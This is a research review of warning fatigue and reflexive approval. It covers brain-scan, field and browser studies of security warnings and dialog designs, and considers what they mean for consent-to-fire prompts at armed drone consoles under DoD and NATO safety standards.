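# Warning fatigue and reflexive approval: evidence from computers, hospitals, railways and airports, and what it means for weapon release

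## Consent-to-fire prompts and the ways approval becomes automatic

Warning fatigue is the decline in attention people give to a warning, alarm or confirmation request after seeing it many times. Most of the evidence comes from civilian work, including security messages on computers, monitors and drug alerts in hospitals, and baggage screening at airports. The same concern applies to weapon consoles, where designers can keep a person involved by adding a *consent-to-fire prompt*, a step that holds back the weapon, or keeps a target from going forward for attack, until a person approves. The prompt is a safeguard only if that person looks at the case. *Reflexive approval* means approving a prompt without examining the facts that should decide the answer. If nearly every prompt deserves approval, people may begin to approve them all, whatever they show.

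### From detection to release

Published safety requirements specify enough of the steps to describe a generic console, though any particular weapon may differ in some details. In this example, an operator on the ground controls an armed unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's sensors detect a vehicle, and software classifies it by type. The operator's screen shows the vehicle, its surroundings and any data the system holds on friendly forces nearby. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a similar arrangement, in which machine learning detects and defines the target and the operator then decides whether to engage. She does not count such a weapon as autonomous, because the decision stays with the operator.

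The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) requires the console to identify the selected weapon to the operator before release, and recommends keeping the release mechanism unpowered until as late as practical. The operator arms the weapon with one control and then releases it with another. Each action sends its own message, and the system checks that both messages are valid and in the right order before releasing the weapon. The operator can cancel the release until then. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) requires that a single action be enough to stop the processing of a missile launch and make the missile safe.

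The operator consents between seeing the target displayed and pressing those controls. In that interval, the operator has to decide whether the vehicle is correctly labelled and whether it is proper to attack it. Arming and releasing only carry out that decision, so an operator who has skipped it can still perform both actions perfectly.

### What the standards require, and against which errors

*Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations* (Brown, 1989), written at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, called for "two or more unique operator actions" to start any potentially hazardous function, chosen so that an operator is unlikely to perform them by accident. NATO kept the rule almost word for word in 2016 and added a check on the sequence. The Department of Defense applied it to firing, requiring at least two independent messages, each the result of a separate action,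 and not both from the launching platform. NASA's civil counterpart requires an operator who overrides a software function to take two independent actions, and does not allow a single software event or action to set off an identified hazard.

None of this requires two people. The "Two Person Rule" in NATO's publication requires at least two programmers to know each software module thoroughly. The American firing rule does not strictly require even one person. The Department of Defense wrote it for an "authorized entity" because control of some unmanned systems may pass from people to machines. US policy on human judgment in the use of force governs whether a person must judge the case.

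These rules take their shape from the accidents that prompted them, in which a machine did something nobody wanted it to do. Brown had in mind a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave several patients lethal overdoses, and an industrial robot that struck and killed a worker at a Ford casting plant. NATO's definitions similarly class the firing of a projectile as a "safety-related event" and *inadvertent* firing as the hazard. A second, separate action has a good chance of stopping errors such as a knocked switch, a stray signal or a command out of order.

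MIL-STD-1472H, the US military's human-engineering standard, requires users to acknowledge any entry with "irreversible or potentially destructive consequences" before the system acts on it. If a typed command is destructive, the system must first display the consequences so that the user can review them and then cancel or confirm. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an audit of a design kit for space software, reproduces these provisions from the standard's section on information systems. They apply to computer systems in general, so they cover deleting a file as well as more dangerous actions.

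People who study human error separate slips from mistakes. A *slip* is an unintended action, such as pressing "release" while reaching for "zoom". A *mistake* is an intended action based on a false belief, such as firing on a friendly vehicle believing it is hostile. The two-action rule works against slips, because few people slip twice in the correct order. It does very little against mistakes, because an operator who believes the vehicle is hostile wants to fire and will arm and release deliberately. A display of consequences can catch a mistake, but only if it includes the fact that the operator has wrong. The message "Missile will engage track 14" is accurate but doesn't help an operator who has misidentified track 14.

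The military documents do address this problem, but only through general cautions about information and trust. The Department of Defense warned in 2007 that an operator who relies on an unmanned system to tell hostile from friendly forces, and trusts it too much or too little, could cause a friendly-fire death. It added that the operator may need to know how reliable the system's information is. NATO advises buyers to ask whether the supplier has analysed cognitive overload and ambiguous displays. The precise requirements, which set the number and order of actions, concern inadvertent activation.

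### An alarm and a consent prompt fail in opposite directions

Much of the research on warning fatigue concerns alarms, and its results do not transfer directly to consent prompts. Many alarms are false or need no action, so staff who have heard hundreds of them respond late or not at all, and the harm comes when they fail to respond to a rare real emergency. If the steps before a consent prompt work reasonably well, approval is usually the right answer, and the harm comes when the operator too easily approves one of the rare cases that should be refused.

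Suppose one target in a hundred should be refused. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 99 times out of 100, and a supervisor who counts correct decisions will see an excellent record. The operator also learns little from experience, because carelessly approving a sound target turns out well, and carelessly approving an unsound one may never be discovered. The controls make refusing easier than approving, since stopping a launch takes one action and completing it takes at least two, but the operator still gets far more practice at approving because almost every target is sound.

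Some prompts combine a request for consent with a caution, for instance that friendly forces are close to the target. The caution acts as an alarm, and the operator may come to ignore it because it is so often wrong, while still treating the target data with care.

### Six mechanisms

At least six different processes can produce reflexive approval. They can occur together, and they look much the same to an observer because each results in quick approval of something that should have been refused.

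| Mechanism | What happens | Example at a weapon console |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens, and recovers at least partly after a rest | The target screen has looked the same two hundred times, and the operator's eyes no longer travel over the details |
| Cry-wolf effect | People learn to distrust an alarm that has often been false | "Friendly forces nearby" has been wrong all week, so the operator dismisses it and fires |
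| Automation bias | A person accepts a machine's recommendation in place of a search for evidence | The software labels a lorry a rocket launcher, and the operator does not check the picture |
| Low-prevalence effect | People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare | After a month of sound targets, the operator ends the search early and overlooks an ambulance |
| Automatised action sequence | A practised series of acts runs to its end on cue | The operator's hands have finished "select, arm, release" before the operator has considered the case |
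| Lack of time | The decision falls due before the check can finish | An incoming missile leaves ten seconds, and the check takes thirty |

Of these, habituation has been studied the longest. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises the research for readers outside psychology, drawing largely on work that Catharine Rankin and others published in 2009. Habituation is the simplest form of learning, and biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa. It lets an animal save energy for stimuli that matter by no longer responding to those that never have. The learning is *non-associative*, meaning that repetition alone is enough, without any reward or punishment. It also happens without awareness, so operators who report in good faith that they read every prompt may be wrong, and their reports are poor evidence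 of whether they do.

Philip Groves and Richard Thompson gave the standard theoretical account in 1970. On their view, a repeated stimulus sets off two opposed processes: habituation, which weakens the response with each repetition, and sensitisation, a rise in general arousal that strengthens responses for a time. The observed response is the sum of the two, so a loud or frightening stimulus may get a stronger reaction at first and a weaker one only later. Rankin and her colleagues catalogued the regularities of habituation. The response declines faster when the stimulus is repeated more often, and some of it returns after a pause. Responses to similar stimuli can also decline, which is called *generalisation of habituation*. Neuroscientists have not settled the cause. Some attribute the fall in brain activity to local fatigue in the neurons that respond to the stimulus, others to the brain's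 prediction of what is coming, and Vance and colleagues judge that both probably contribute.

Under MIL-STD-1472H, as Astro UXDS reproduces it, prompts must appear in a standardised area of the display, and formats must be consistent across all the systems the same people use. Consistency helps an operator find a message and understand it quickly. But it also creates the uniform repetition that habituation depends on, and makes operators more likely to treat a grave message with the same indifference as trivial ones. Experiments with computer security warnings have measured how quickly people stop looking.

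Habit is easy to confuse with habituation. Vance and colleagues, quoting earlier psychologists, define habit as "learned sequences of acts that have become automatic responses to specific cues". It is associative, and the sequence grows stronger because it keeps working. They place habituation at the attention stage of processing a warning and habit at the final stage, behaviour, so an operator can have either problem without the other. A habituated operator might glance at the screen, take in nothing new and then press the controls deliberately. Habit might lead an operator to press them before noticing an ambulance they would otherwise have seen. Military drill makes this second case a real possibility, because it is meant to produce fast and dependable sequences of action under stress.

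### Why the remedy depends on the mechanism

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. If operators have habituated to a screen, changing its appearance may make them look at it again. That would not help an operator with automation bias, who may read the whole screen and still accept the software's choice of target. That operator needs independent evidence and some idea of how often the software is wrong. If operators distrust a warning because it has so often been false, the remedy is fewer false alarms, and making the warning louder would probably deepen the distrust. If approval has become an automatic sequence of actions, a control that changes position or a question with no standard answer might interrupt it, though both would also delay legitimate shots. Where operators miss bad targets because they are so rare, a supervisor could insert artificial ones, as airports do with images of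 weapons in baggage. If operators have ten seconds to decide and the check takes thirty, redesigning the screen will help only if it shortens the check. Otherwise, someone has to do the check earlier or find more time.

Misdiagnosing the cause of a bad approval can also make matters worse. Adding confirmation steps is a natural response, and it is the right one if the operator slipped. But if the operator had habituated to the prompts, extra steps add to the repetition that caused the bad approval, and if the operator was short of time, they leave even less.

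Two terms from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people decide on uncertain evidence, help in judging whether a remedy has worked. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, here sound and unsound targets. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person demands before saying yes. At a consent prompt, the operator is looking for faults, so "yes" means "something is wrong" and an operator who says it refuses to fire. An operator with poor sensitivity overlooks an ambulance because it looks like any other vehicle on the display. An operator with a strict criterion notices that its shape is odd but approves anyway because it does not seem odd enough to justify stopping.

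A stern briefing after an accident may only shift the operators' criterion, so that they refuse more sound and unsound targets alike without getting better at telling them apart. In air defence, refusing a sound target can mean letting a missile through. A better picture, or ten more seconds to study it, can raise sensitivity, so that operators refuse more of the unsound targets without refusing more of the sound ones. Refusals rise in both cases, so counting them doesn't show which change occurred. An evaluator has to give operators targets already known to be sound or unsound and record how often they refuse each kind.

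## Repeated security warnings in the brain and in a three-week field test

In 2018, Vance and colleagues reviewed experiments on security warnings. Each experiment took place in a single session, often with far more warnings than a computer user would see in a day. Researchers can see attention fall during a single session, but not whether a night's rest restores it, and many of the experiments didn't measure whether people who look at warnings less also obey them less. Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments to find out. They recorded brain activity and eye movements over five working days in one, and how students answered permission warnings on their own phones over three weeks in the other.

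### Five days in a brain scanner

Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 from an American university spent half an hour in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds apiece: 80 showings of warnings that always looked the same ("static" warnings), 80 of warnings that changed their appearance, 80 of ordinary software screens, and 20 software screens that were new that day. The new screens were a control for tiredness, which weakens responses to all images, whereas habituation weakens responses only to repeated ones. To keep the participants engaged, Vance and colleagues asked them to rate how severe each image's content was, and the participants did so 99.8% of the time.

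The scanner tracked blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells are more active. When people see the same image repeatedly, the brain responds less to it, an effect neuroscientists call *repetition suppression*. An eye tracker recorded a similar effect. People make fewer *fixations* (the pauses in which the eye takes in detail) on a picture they have seen before, even if they don't consciously recognise it.

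Within each day, brain activity declined from one showing to the next in six regions, including the visual pathways on both sides of the brain. Average fixations per image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Much of the decline came early. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier conference report by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues on the same fifteen people, described a dramatic drop after the second showing. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, describes another experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

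Attention partly recovered overnight. In the eye-tracking model, the number of fixations on a warning fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repeat, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings of the day. It rose by 0.37 at the first showing the next day, so by these estimates a night's rest restored roughly half of the day's loss, and the shortfall accumulated over the week. The overnight recovery may also shrink from day to day. The eye-tracking data suggested this, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day, but a direct test found no downward trend in the scans.

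The changing warnings were *polymorphic*, meaning that their appearance differed from one showing to the next. The idea comes from the theory that the brain compares each new stimulus with a stored model of earlier ones and responds less when they match. A warning that keeps changing should match less well. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, had already tested polymorphic designs in a scanner with 25 people. Of twelve variations, four held attention best:

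- a symbol such as an exclamation mark
- a red background
- a jiggle as the warning appears
- a zoom that makes it grow

In the five-day experiment, each polymorphic warning appeared once a day in each of these forms. Fixations on them fell about a third more slowly within a day than those on the static warnings, and about a fifth more slowly over the week.

This advantage is less certain than the decline. Polymorphic warnings drew fewer fixations than static ones at the start. Vance and colleagues attributed this to the animations, since people cannot fixate on a moving warning, and so compared rates of decline instead of total fixations. In the scans, the difference between the two kinds of warning was modest in most of the regions where it appeared, and the statistical threshold for identifying those regions was lenient.

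*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used a much stricter threshold with 22 new participants. It did not test polymorphic warnings, but it found the same general decline, which continued across six showings of each image. Activity rose in parts of a brain network associated with mind-wandering. Warnings provoked more activity than neutral software screens in some regions, including one linked to the anticipation of bad events, but in those regions the responses to both faded by about the same amount. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that an earlier scanner study found people habituated more to warnings than to general software. Neither study found that a message's seriousness protected it from habituation. Kirwan and several co-authors also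 worked on the 2018 paper, so the 2020 study is not an independent replication.

### Three weeks of installing apps

People who look at a warning less may still obey it just as often, because they can recognise it at a glance and may already have decided on the right response. The field experiment therefore measured *adherence*, the share of warnings that people obey when they should.

The study began with 134 students, and the results include the 102 who took part on at least seven days. They used an Android app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Each weekday the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, and the students had to install three on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: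 charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data.

The researchers told the students in advance to refuse any app that asked for one of the four risky permissions, tested them on the list, and warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. As at a consent prompt, most requests deserved approval, and the important error was approving one that did not. The students saw 7,248 warnings in all, or just under five per student per weekday. Of these, 2,695 (37%) listed a risky permission.

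For 55 students, the warning always looked the same apart from the permissions it listed. The other 47 saw a polymorphic warning, which had 16 variations, half of them animated with effects such as a flip, a flash or a swing. The store showed each student four variations in random order, then switched to four new ones after four days. Because of the four-day cycle, new designs didn't always appear after a weekend, when rest alone might have revived attention.

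Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the static group refused 55% and the polymorphic group 76%.

Vance and colleagues analysed the decline with a logistic regression, which models the odds that a student refuses a risky app. The odds at the start were about 8 to 1. Each warning a student saw, safe or risky, lowered them by about 2.7% in the static group and about 1.2% in the polymorphic group. If *n* is the number of warnings seen so far, and if the smaller terms in the model are left out, the logarithm of the odds is roughly:

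- static: 2.08 − 0.027*n*
- polymorphic: 2.08 − 0.012*n*

The average student saw 71 warnings. For that number, the two formulas give refusal rates of 54% and 77%, close to what the researchers observed. If the polymorphic group's refusal rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached 54% after about 160 warnings, or nearly seven weeks. Changing the warnings' appearance would then only have delayed the decline. The three-week test was too short to show whether the rate would have kept falling or levelled off.

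Students were also more likely to refuse a risky warning after a break of a day or more, with odds about 2.2 times as high as without one. This estimate is shaky because it reaches the conventional level of significance only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Vance and colleagues had also predicted that responses to polymorphic warnings would recover better overnight, reasoning that the brain forms a weaker memory of something that keeps changing and loses it sooner. They found no sign of this in the scans, the eye movements or the students' choices, although polymorphism did slow the decline from one warning to the next.

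Habituation may not fully explain the drop in adherence. Installing a risky app never harmed a student, so some may have learned to distrust the warnings, a cry-wolf effect. Refusing also took effort, because a student who refused a risky app had to find another, and the store made sure that at least one of the first three apps each student chose was risky. Vance and colleagues answer that installing risky apps was just as harmless for the polymorphic group, whose adherence held up much better. This is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to the changing appearance of the polymorphic group's warnings. But distrust or impatience could still have caused that group's 11-point loss, and a similar part of the static group's 32-point loss.

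The regression covers only the risky warnings, so it cannot show whether the changing designs helped the students tell risky apps from safe ones or only made them more likely to refuse any app.

The students' task was probably easier than an operator's. They only had to look for four items they had already learned, whereas an operator may have to interpret an ambiguous picture. More than a third of the warnings called for refusal, so the students regularly practiced refusing, which they would rarely have done if only one case in a hundred had been bad. They also saw only about five warnings a day, and someone who sees fifty would probably habituate faster.

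The low stakes may have had the opposite effect. Students who slipped up risked some course credit and perhaps some privacy, and people deciding whether to kill someone may well take more care for longer. The experiment can't show how much longer. Students with an average age of 22, completing an assigned task for credit and up to $40, are also a poor substitute for trained crews who answer to a commander.

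In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Vance urged designers first to show as few warnings as they could, and only then to add visual novelty. Both experiments somewhat support that order, since people habituated to the polymorphic warnings too, and some attention returned after a pause without warnings.

### Habituation to one message can weaken another

Showing fewer warnings will help less if people have already habituated to other messages that look the same. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether clicking through a harmless notification makes people careless with a security warning they have not yet seen in the task.

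They recruited 600 American adults online to sort pictures of Batman into animations and photographs, under time pressure and for a small bonus. After each picture, a box showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The box copied the style of the Firefox browser's request to share the user's location. Some participants saw a security warning instead of the score box after their first picture. Others saw it after their fifteenth, having dismissed 14 boxes. The task ended when the warning appeared, so each participant saw only one and nobody could have habituated to it during the task.

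The researchers used four warnings that resembled the score box to different degrees. The percentages below follow from the odds in their regression.

| Warning | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted with no boxes beforehand | Accepted after 14 boxes | Change in odds (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closest | 25% | 46% | × 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% | × 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
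| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Distant | 13% | 8% | × 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |
| Save a program file | Distant | 3% | 3% | × 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |

Fourteen harmless boxes nearly doubled the share of people who accepted the location request. The result for the add-on warning is weaker because its interval includes the possibility of no change, and it is significant only on a one-sided test. The researchers detected no carry-over to the two warnings that looked different, but they could have missed even a large effect for the program file because so few people accepted it.

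Response times showed a similar gradient. After 14 boxes, people answered the location request about 1.1 seconds faster than people who had seen none, and the add-on warning about 0.7 seconds faster. The paper lists the program-file warning among those with no change, but its figures show that people answered that warning about half a second faster too, a statistically significant difference. A distinctive appearance may therefore have reduced the carry-over without removing it.

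Tiredness does not explain the pattern. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and those who had dismissed 14 boxes responded to it no faster than those who had dismissed none. But Vance and colleagues accept that some participants may have become absorbed in the sorting or learned where to click. That practice might have helped more with the location and add-on warnings if their buttons were in familiar places.

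The effect of visual similarity is also hard to isolate, because the four warnings covered different requests. People may have refused to save a program file because it seemed out of place in a picture-sorting task, regardless of how the warning looked. A cleaner test would have shown the same warning in two styles, one like the score box and one unlike it.

The group later ran two field experiments and another brain-scanning study. In *The Fog of Warnings*, a later paper with the same main title, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report that habituation to everyday notifications again carried over to security warnings, and that designers could limit this by making warnings look different or require a different action to answer. They also argue that the carry-over can affect people who are able to tell a warning from a notification. If so, teaching people to recognise the important message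 would not be enough to make them examine it.

If a weapon console shows all its messages in the same format, an operator who dismisses dozens of routine messages a shift may already be habituated to a consent-to-fire prompt the first time it appears.

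## Dialogs that force attention, and browser warnings in everyday use

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, but people can still approve without reading. A designer can also make the approve button wait until the user has dealt with the fact that should decide the answer. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of doing this. They used the name *attractor* for any change to a dialog that draws the eye to the deciding fact, and some of their attractors also blocked the answer for a time. The simplest only changed the look of the text, to yellow on black in the style of American safety labels. Four others blocked the risky answer:

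- a delay of five seconds, while a yellow highlight travelled from the button to the important text
- a gradual reveal, in which the text vanished and came back letter by letter
- a swipe, in which the user had to run the mouse across the text
- typing, in which the user had to retype the text and could not paste it

The block applied only to the risky option, so people could refuse or close the dialog at any time, much as an operator can stop a launch with a single action.

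### One exposure to a new design

The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows request to install Microsoft software. The 2,277 people who reached this dialog each saw it once, with either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" as the publisher.

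With a plain dialog, the false name made almost no difference, with 63% installing the software from the real publisher and 61% from the fake one. The figures were 60% and 32% when people had to retype the name, and 60% and 31% with the highlight and delay. In signal detection terms, these attractors improved sensitivity, because people refused far more of the bad installations and hardly any more of the good ones. Yellow text did nearly as well, at 65% and 39%.

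Reading the name did not always change the decision. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick that name out of a list afterwards and eight could not. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. An operator could likewise type a track number correctly without asking what the track was.

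A second experiment, with 573 people, was less encouraging. The dialog now asked for permission either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to open every file on the computer. With a plain dialog, 57% granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. With a ten-second delay, 24% and 19% did, mostly because the wait made people give up whatever the request was. Typing cut the figures to 23% and 7%. The groups with attractors had only about 30 to 37 people each, and typing was the only design that clearly beat the plain dialog, on a measure that left out people who knew what they had granted. Still, a delay that reduces bad approvals may be reducing good ones just as much.

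### Noticing a change after many repetitions

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues began their third experiment by trying to habituate people. They asked 872 participants to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog had a status line that counted the dialogs answered so far, and only the "yes" button worked. After about two and a half minutes, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. The researchers counted how many people pressed "no" the first time this instruction appeared.

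| Design | Typical number of dialogs before the change | Seconds per dialog by then | Noticed the change at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Plain, stopped after 22 dialogs | 22 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Yellow on black, stopped after 22 dialogs | 22 | 1.1 | 19% |
| Highlight and delay | 15 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Highlight and gradual reveal | 15 | 7.4 | 56% |
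| Highlight and swipe | 18 | 4.5 | 43% |
| Swipe | 17 | 5.1 | 58% |
| Typing | 6 | 15.9 | 73% |

Yellow text worked well on people who saw it once but was almost useless after repetition. Every design that blocked the answer did much better, though even when people had to type, about a quarter still pressed "yes" when the text told them to press "no".

The comparison is somewhat biased against the plain dialog. Blocking the answer slows people down, so those who had to type had seen only six dialogs when the instruction appeared, while those with the plain version had seen 54. Stopping the plain dialog after 22 made no difference, but nobody saw it only six times. The researchers also point out that people annoyed by a slow dialog had more reason to try the "no" button once it became available.

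In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues addressed the first of these problems in *Harder to Ignore?* by fixing the number of dialogs. Some people saw one dialog before the instruction appeared, others saw three or twenty, and another group answered dialogs for 150 seconds. As exposure increased, the share who noticed the change fell threefold without an attractor, and it also fell with some of the attractors. It did not fall with the swipe and typing attractors, the two that made people interact with the text itself.

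In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues reran the plain dialog and swipe parts of that study in 2019 with the original software. These are the shares of people who noticed the change in each study, calculated from the counts in *Replication* for groups of 87 to 114 people.

| Dialogs seen beforehand | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
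| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

After twenty dialogs, more than twice as many people noticed the change with the swipe as without it. But the 2019 results did not support the claim that the swipe resists habituation. In the swipe groups, the share who noticed fell from 55% to 37%, whereas it had barely declined in the 2014 figures. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 2019 one less than 2% of the time. People may learn to swipe without reading, as they learn to click.

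The swipe also still slowed people down after twenty dialogs, when people in the 2019 study typically took 4.7 seconds to answer with it and 2.0 seconds without it. Typing took longer, and people still needed about 16 seconds per dialog at the end of the 2013 experiment.

### Putting money at stake

People in these experiments lost nothing by pressing the wrong button. Someone with a lot to lose, such as an operator deciding whether to fire, might keep reading the warnings and not habituate. Busse and colleagues tested a small version of this idea by putting money at stake.

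In Busse and colleagues' main experiment, each dialog asked whether to display an inspirational quotation. Participants were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". For some, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus, up to 50 cents, and accepting a single "Unknown" message cancelled the bonus. Others had no bonus. The researchers later offered everyone the full amount. Participants first saw one, three or twenty messages signed by the university, then one signed "Unknown", and then 40 more that were mostly or partly signed by the university. The results cover 1,236 people.

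Busse and colleagues modelled each person's rate of wrong acceptances. The estimates below compare people in each condition with those who saw one good message first, in a plain dialog, with no bonus.

| Change | Effect on wrong acceptances, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Twenty good messages first | +16 (+9 to +23) |
| Bonus of 2.5 cents a message | −12 (−18 to −7) |
| Bonus of 10 cents a message | −14 (−20 to −9) |
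| Swipe | −3 (−10 to +4) |
| Further effect of the swipe after twenty good messages | −15 (−26 to −3) |

People made fewer mistakes when they had a bonus to lose, and after twenty good messages most of them never accepted a bad one. Without a bonus, at least half accepted the first bad message.

But money did not remove the effect of repetition. By these estimates, people who had a 10-cent bonus and had seen twenty good messages did about as well as unpaid people who had seen only one. The researchers compared models with every combination of interactions, and the best-fitting one had no interaction between money and repetition, which suggests that the bonus lowered the error rate by a similar amount at every level of exposure. That model did include an interaction between the swipe and repetition, with the swipe cancelling almost the whole effect of the twenty messages. The swipe did better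 here than in the straight replication, so its value after long use remains uncertain.

The 16-point rise doesn't isolate the effect of habituation either. Bad messages made up about half of the later messages for people who started with one good message, but only about one in twenty for people who started with twenty. The second group may have made more mistakes partly because bad messages were so rare.

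The experiment undermines the assumption that having something to lose protects people from the effects of repetition, but it is hard to say how far these findings apply to lethal decisions. The two bonuses differed in how quickly people earned money, but both put at most 50 cents at risk, so the experiment did not test whether a larger stake works better. The loss was also immediate, because the bonus counter dropped to zero as soon as someone made a mistake. People who lost more the first time were slightly more careful afterwards. An operator has far more at stake but may get no such reminder after a bad approval.

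Being answerable to someone can also give users a stake in their answers. In 2007, José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón tried telling email users that other people could read their answers to security dialogs, and adapted the warnings to the situation. According to Busse and colleagues, these changes resisted habituation in a laboratory study, but the auditing took too much work for many uses of the internet. An armed force could manage that work more easily, provided someone reviewed the answers.

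### What people do with real browser warnings

Laboratory studies had led many security specialists to conclude that people ignore nearly all warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this conclusion in ordinary browsing. It used anonymised data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their usage data with the browser makers, and measured how they responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013.

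The browsers showed three kinds of warning. Malware warnings appeared for sites that could infect a computer, and phishing warnings for sites that impersonate others to steal passwords. SSL warnings, named after the encryption protocol, appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had reached the real website. An attacker might be intercepting the traffic, or the site's owner might only have set it up badly.

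| Warning | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% | Almost always right |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% | Almost always right |
| Connection | 33% | 70% | Often a false alarm |

People therefore heeded most warnings of five of the six types. This is strong evidence that warnings can work, and it comes from people facing what they took to be real risks on their own computers. The sixth type, Chrome's connection warning, failed badly under the same conditions.

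Rarity is part of the explanation, because attention can recover between warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reported that most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month. People in the attractor experiments saw a dialog every few seconds, and the students who installed apps for Vance and colleagues saw about five each weekday.

Chrome users ignored 70% of connection warnings and 23% of malware warnings, but rarity does not explain the difference. Over roughly a month, browsers that displayed any connection warnings displayed about 3.7 on average, and those that displayed any malware warnings displayed about 2.8.

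Accuracy probably accounts for more of that gap. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong, while an earlier study had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off false connection warnings. Frequent false warnings can lead people to ignore real ones. Chrome's malware warnings fit this explanation too. People ignored between 11% and 25% of them, depending on the week, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate rose when a well-known site carried an advertisement from a dangerous source. People may have disbelieved those warnings because they trusted the site.

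Among the connection warnings, people also ignored the most common kind most often and most quickly. Warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer made up 56% of the total, and people clicked through 82% of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through 57% of them, half within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. Expired certificates may also surprise people, because they often appear on sites that worked properly on their last visit.

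Some of the difference between the two browsers arises because Firefox could remember a decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turned back from one suspect site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one ignored warning out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten. Firefox's figure for connection warnings is also based on only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people using test versions.

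Technical knowledge did not reliably make people heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more expert than average, ignored 35% of phishing warnings, while Firefox users on Windows ignored 9%. The researchers did not measure expertise directly, and the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning. Still, the results give little reason to expect that skilled people will examine warnings more carefully because they understand them better.

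### Wording, layout and extra clicks

Felt and colleagues tried to improve Chrome's connection warning by rewriting it in plain language and redesigning its layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They tested the changes separately on people using early versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 results for each design.

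With the old warning, 31% of people turned back. With the new wording, 32% turned back in the old layout and 58% in the new one, so almost all the gain came from the layout. When Google released the redesigned warning to everyone in August 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% in the count that ended in January 2015. The novelty would probably have worn off by then, although people who see one warning a month have little chance to get used to it.

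The redesign did not make people understand the danger. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new wording, 49% chose correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 38% with the old wording. Most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk.

Felt and colleagues could not separate real attacks from false alarms in Chrome's usage reports, so they could not tell whether people had become better at recognising an attack or just more willing to turn back. The survey makes the second explanation more likely. This is still a success for a browser maker, because turning back usually does little harm, unlike holding fire in air defence.

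The evidence on extra clicks is mixed. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to ignore and Firefox's took one, yet people ignored Chrome's more often. Ignoring a Firefox connection warning took three clicks, and people who reached the last dialog confirmed 85% of the time. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they first see a warning, and that further clicks only carry out the decision. Felt and colleagues, drawing on later work as well, put the benefit of extra steps at 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on how demanding each step is. An operator who has already decided to fire could pass through a second confirmation in the same way, unless it shows a fact the operator has not yet considered.

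These browser counts are more than a decade old, and the warnings have changed since. In 2018, Robert Reeder, Adrienne Porter Felt and others published a study of how people react to warnings during everyday browsing. They write in the abstract, as listed by the research portal CPS-VO, that better design has raised adherence rates but that the rates "could still be higher".

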